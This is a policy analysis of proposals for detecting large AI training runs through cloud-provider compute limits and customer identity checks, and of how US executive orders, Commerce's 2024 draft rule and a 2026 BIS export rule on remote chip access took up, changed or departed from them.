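Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose detecting divided training runs from three quantities together: the total number of operations, the number per second, and the speed of the network between machines. The provider treats a job that exceeds the limits on all three as training, and marks one that exceeds one or two as potentially training. It does not flag a job below all three limits.

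A second procedure examines all of a customer's suspicious jobs. It adds together jobs that run one after another and jobs that run at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the combined total or rate is too high, someone inspects the customer. For individual jobs, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ that US rules used, so that the parts of a divided run would still be noticed.

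The limit on the rate solves a problem with Egan and Heim's running total, which has no set period. Seferis and Fist would set the limit so low that a developer who stayed within it would need at least three to four years to train a frontier model, and by then the model would no longer be at the frontier. Spreading 10²⁶ operations over three years comes to about 10¹⁸ per second, roughly what 1,070 H100s can do at peak speed. A customer can't get below that rate by dividing the work into successive jobs.

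They argue that disguise would fail because a training run still needs a certain amount of compute, speed and communication, even if the customer adds misleading activity. If the limits are below what frontier training requires, adding activity can't bring a run under them. This makes the method harder to fool than a classifier that looks for subtle patterns, but also much less precise, because a large inference service could exceed the same limits. The method finds customers who could be training, and an inspector then has to find out whether they are. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections because they expect few companies to be involved, but a limit as low as 10²⁴ operations would also catch customers with only a few servers.

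Seferis and Fist did not try the method on real or simulated customers. They conclude that detection is "likely feasible" by reasoning from assumptions about the industry, including these:

- Fewer than ten providers can support frontier training.
- Providers record the necessary measurements and know who each customer is.
- Providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
- Large-scale training requires heavy communication between machines.

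The second procedure depends heavily on the assumption about identity, because it adds up jobs under a single customer's name. If a shell company gets through the identity checks, its jobs are never added to those of the customer behind it. The method therefore makes good use of reliable customer records but can't make up for poor ones. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that providers share reports only to a limited extent so far, and that a full system would need cooperation between governments, including those of the US and China. The number of capable providers also depends on how much compute a frontier model needs. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take 3,200 H100s about three months at 40 percent of peak speed, and more companies can supply a cluster of that size than one of tens of thousands of chips.

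Seferis and Fist worry most about the assumption that training needs heavy communication. They cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which researchers trained models on separate groups of machines with about 500 times less communication than usual. The models had at most 1 billion weights, and the experiments used four servers with eight chips each. They argue that training a frontier model would produce noticeable traffic even with a thousand times less communication. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, so the sites would have to move very large files even if they exchanged updates only occasionally. The method would fail if developers could train the parts of a frontier model almost independently and join them at the end, and the experiments were too small to show whether this is possible.

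Reinforcement learning also makes this assumption less reliable. A model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts its weights to favor the successful ones. Making the attempts is inference, which separate groups of chips can do with much less communication than ordinary training requires. The runs that Rahman and Tajdari list include no reinforcement learning, so their accuracy figures don't show how the classifier would label it. If a developer uses most of a cluster's time to generate attempts, the workload may look to the provider much like that of a company serving a model.

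## How US rules took up the idea, and the objections

Ten days after Egan and Heim published their paper, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report some customers. Officials had probably written most of the order before the paper came out, and GovAI and Microsoft had made similar proposals earlier in the year, so the timing does not show that the paper influenced it. In January 2021, President Trump's Executive Order 13984 had already directed Commerce to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers, and the department asked for public comments that September, according to BIS.

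The 2021 order was aimed at hackers who rent US servers to launch attacks. A hacker may need only one cheap server, so a rule against hacking has to cover small accounts, which a rule about frontier AI can ignore because frontier developers need thousands of chips. Commerce later put both aims into one draft rule, and much of what the industry disliked about it came from combining them.

### The test in the AI order

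The reporting duty was in section 4.2 of the AI order, which the Federal Register published as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Commerce had to propose a rule under which US cloud companies would report foreign customers who used their services to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce had its own definition of such a model, an interim test applied. It covered a model if the training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the cluster met these conditions:

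- All the machines were in one data center.
- The network connecting them ran at more than 100 gigabits per second.
- The cluster could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

The executive order included all of Egan and Heim's signals: the quantity of compute, the size of the cluster and its networking. A provider can tell the cluster's size and networking from what the customer requests. The quantity is harder to determine because the executive order counted only the operations used to train one model, so a provider would have had to work out how much of the customer's bill came from a single training run.

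The speed condition also made the test much narrower than its threshold of 10²⁶ total operations suggests. A cluster needs about 100,000 H100s to reach 10²⁰ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, or half as many with 8-bit numbers. In a comment to BIS that December, Heim and Egan calculated that 48,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 60 days at 40 percent of peak speed. That cluster peaks at 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in 16-bit and 9.5 × 10¹⁹ in 8-bit, so the interim test would not have covered the run. Heim and Egan nevertheless described the test as covering all models above 10²⁶ operations.

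The order went further than the paper in requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government, and companies that owned very large clusters to report those clusters. These requirements covered in-house training, which a check on cloud customers cannot detect. Because American developers were supposed to report directly, the cloud reports could be limited to foreign customers.

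### What Heim and Egan told Commerce

Heim and Egan's December submission answered BIS's request for comments on how export controls should treat cloud access to restricted chips. They welcomed the order as the basis of a KYC scheme and supported 10²⁶ as the first threshold because it excluded existing models but would cover the next generation. Their main reservation was that the order defined the models by their usefulness for cyberattacks. Commerce could later revise the definition to exclude models with other dangerous abilities, so they asked Commerce to include those abilities explicitly.

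They again wanted to restrict only organizations on the Entity List, and they gave a new reason to wait before restricting whole countries. American companies would probably be the first to build the next generation of models, and the order would require them to share their test results with the government. Officials would therefore learn about a serious danger early and could cut off foreign customers' access at once. The plan is sensible as long as the American lead is longer than the government's reaction time. It also relied on a reporting duty that lasted only another 13 months.

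Heim and Egan also wanted Commerce to monitor compute use below the threshold. Providers would report every six months how much compute they supplied to each region. A sharp rise in small jobs from China might mean that developers were splitting up their training runs, or that they were sending minor work to US clouds to free their own chips for training. Reporting these totals would take providers little work, but a Chinese company renting through a shell company in Singapore would be counted in the wrong region.

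Heim and Egan make stronger claims about detection in the submission than in the paper. In the submission's appendix, they aim to show that providers can tell large training runs from other work "with high accuracy", and they suggest several of the signs in network traffic and chip activity that Heim and colleagues set out the following year. They also mention the type of program running on each chip, although they say in the main text that providers will not need system-level data. They present these signs as early research and report no tests of them.

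### The draft rule of January 2024

Commerce published its draft on January 29, 2024, as BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The draft implemented both executive orders, and the result differed a good deal from what Egan and Heim had proposed:

| | Egan and Heim | Commerce's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Whose identity the provider checks | Every customer above the compute threshold, American or foreign | Every foreign customer, including users of free trials |
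| When it checks | Before the customer passes the threshold | Normally before it opens the account |
| What it reports | Above-threshold customers who match a high-risk profile | Deals with foreigners that could result in the training of a large model |
| What counts as large | A number of operations | Technical conditions that Commerce would publish later |

For each foreign customer, the provider would record the name, address, means of payment, contact details and IP addresses, and the places from which the customer would use the service. The draft, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, used the Treasury's definition of beneficial owner. A customer was exempt only if the provider established that the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. The provider would therefore have had to check the identification of a foreign student renting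 one small server, but would not have had to report an American start-up with American owners, however much compute it rented.

Under the draft, a provider had to report a deal if it had "knowledge" that the deal could result in the training of a large model. The draft took its definition of knowledge from the export regulations, a definition that includes awareness of a high probability. Officials can infer that awareness if a company has deliberately avoided the facts, so a provider could not escape the duty by declining to ask. But the draft did not settle what a provider should conclude from a large order. If "could result" means that the hardware could train such a model, any foreign customer with a big enough cluster qualifies, and the duty is close to a compute threshold. If the provider must have some sign of what the customer intends, it has to find a way to tell training from inference.

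The law firm DWT notes that Commerce asked the public which "red flags" should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a model, so Commerce had evidently not decided this itself. A deal could also come under the rule later if a change in its terms made such training possible, so providers would have had to keep monitoring customers they had already cleared.

A violation of the rule could bring a civil fine of $250,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater, and a person who willfully broke it risked a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison. Egan and Heim had also wanted substantial penalties, but BSA thought the civil fines were enough and that the threat of prison would drive business to foreign cloud providers.

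### Which objections also apply to the paper

Many of BSA's objections concerned how many people the draft covered. To find out which customers were foreign, a provider would have to check all of them. BSA expected this to involve reading documents in many languages and looking up the owners of companies that posed little risk. If a check cost $1,000, it would use up four years of revenue from a small customer who pays $20 a month, but it would hardly matter for one who spends $56 million.

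Egan and Heim answered worries about cost by noting that banking rules affect every customer, while very few companies would reach 10²⁶ operations. BSA asked that customers be allowed to use an account during the identity check, but this matters mainly for small accounts, because someone who orders thousands of chips usually has to negotiate and wait for them anyway.

The legal objection applies however many customers a rule covers. The Stored Communications Act bars cloud companies from giving the government information about their customers, except in a few situations. According to BSA, officials need a subpoena to get a customer's name, address and payment details, a court order for other records, and a warrant for the contents of communications. Commerce's draft would have required providers to hand over some of this information routinely, without a subpoena, court order or warrant.

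Egan and Heim's scheme has the same problem, because a report on one high-risk customer contains the same kind of information as a report on a thousand. They recommended an executive order as the legal basis, but a president cannot repeal a privacy law by executive order. The orders of 2021 and 2023 relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and it is debatable whether the powers in that act override the privacy law. Congress could more safely authorize the reports itself, as it did for banks. The privacy law also has an exception for consent, so providers might be able to require consent from customers who rent above-threshold compute.

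BSA suggested another way around the law: foreign customers would report their own compute use to the government, and the provider would only check that they had done so. This would work quite well for tracking quantity, because the provider knows how much compute the customer is buying and could refuse to supply more until it sees proof of the report. It would be less effective against customers who lie about their identity or purpose, because the government would receive the customer's account without the provider's suspicions. Egan and Heim wanted a high-risk profile for these customers.

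Only a customer could answer some of the draft's questions. A report on a training run would have included its expected dates, the training methods, and the customer's cybersecurity, including any theft of model weights. BSA pointed out that providers often have no access to this information. Egan and Heim's scheme requires only a high-level account of the customer's purpose, but it too depends on what the customer says.

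Resellers are a problem for both plans. The draft required US providers to make sure that foreign resellers of their services checked their own customers, and to drop any reseller that failed to correct its faults within 30 days. BSA objected that a provider cannot see inside a reseller's systems. Egan and Heim would have providers collect details of anyone to whom a customer sublets compute, but a dishonest reseller could leave names out. The provider would still know the reseller's total compute use, so it could at least insist on names once that total was large.

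BSA also asked Commerce to shorten how long providers must keep identity records, from the draft's two years after an account closes to a maximum of 90 days. Stored records attract thieves, and European governments prefer companies to keep as little personal data as possible. But 90 days would be too short for the paper's purposes, because a developer may release a model months after training it, and an investigator who wanted to know who had rented the chips might find no records. Keeping a few dozen large customers' records for longer would also pose much less privacy risk than keeping everyone's.

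BSA also warned that if the US government collected broad information about cloud companies' foreign business, it would find it harder to object when other governments demanded the same. It expected customers to move to foreign clouds without such rules. Heim and Egan thought that data-protection laws and the advantage of a nearby data center would limit this move at first, but they agreed it was a long-term danger, and that US companies might transfer their overseas data centers to foreign owners to escape the rules. They wanted allies to adopt matching KYC schemes. BSA preferred that developers report to their home governments, which would then share the information.

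### From cloud customers back to chips

President Trump rescinded the AI order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This ended both the instruction to collect reports on foreign training runs and the developers' own reporting duty. The 2021 order was not on the list of rescinded orders, so Commerce could still have required the identity checks alone. But in March 2025, AGORA still listed the whole draft as a proposal that Commerce had not finalized.

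KYC next appeared in the rules for selling chips. In January 2026, BIS began considering licenses to export certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China (Introl, *BIS Export Policy Shift*). One condition is that the company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorized remote use (Federal Register, 2026). This puts the duty on buyers in China, whom US officials are much less able to inspect than the American cloud companies Egan and Heim had in mind.

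In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS directly control remote use of restricted chips, as it controls exports of the chips themselves. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In November 2026, BIS restricted cloud access by regulating the chips in the data center, without fully abandoning its earlier position.

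### The export rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a license before shipping advanced chips to an overseas data center if it knows that the data center will provide a significant amount of compute to certain foreign customers. These customers are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. If a data center starts serving such customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator must get the license. BIS decides each application individually, so the rule is not a complete ban.

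"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), or about 760 H100s. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (990 × 16). Its TPP is the same at 8 bits, because the speed doubles when the number of bits halves. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives a matching conversion from an earlier rule, in which 790 million TPP was roughly 50,000 high-end chips.

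The export rule uses TPP, which measures hardware speed, not how many operations a customer performs. A Chinese company with 760 H100s would need more than four years at peak speed to reach 10²⁶ operations, and ten months to reach GPT-4's estimated training compute. Egan and Heim's scheme would not affect the company until its total operations approached the threshold, while the export rule can apply before it has run anything.

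BIS wants to keep these companies from training and running advanced models, but the license requirement depends only on who the customer is and how much capacity it gets. A customer needs a licensed data center whether it uses 1,000 H100s to answer questions from the public or to train a new model. The data center's operator can find the capacity in its contracts. To find where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, the operator has to trace direct and indirect ownership, which is the part of KYC that shell companies are meant to defeat.

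The rule is much closer to a restriction on whole countries than anything Egan and Heim recommended. They wanted to let most Chinese customers keep renting so that the US government could see what those customers were doing. A license application gives the government some information, but a customer who expects a refusal may go to a provider that uses other chips and tells Washington nothing. BIS enforces the rule mainly through its control over the supply of chips. Data centers already serving the listed companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or lose access to chips. Egan and Heim had thought such a threat less effective than a shared purpose.

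A customer could try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips from each of several operators. Morrison Foerster says the rule adds together "linked" data centers, which share resources and workloads over a network, and advises companies to comment on how the total is calculated. A customer would be harder to catch if the operators had no such links. Training one model across their sites would be awkward, but the customer could easily use them to serve a finished model or generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

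The rule also does not create the identity checks that Egan and Heim wanted for customers of data centers inside the US, whether those customers are Chinese or American. BIS describes the rule as a control on overseas data centers, because it applies when chips leave the US or are transferred or put to a different use abroad.

One exception is based on what the customer does. Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, need no license. BIS considers them harmless, but they can use a lot of AI chips, and a company that runs one may also want to train a frontier model. A data center that relies on the exception has to know that its customer is using the chips for recommendations, and it cannot learn this from the number of chips or the address of the customer's headquarters.
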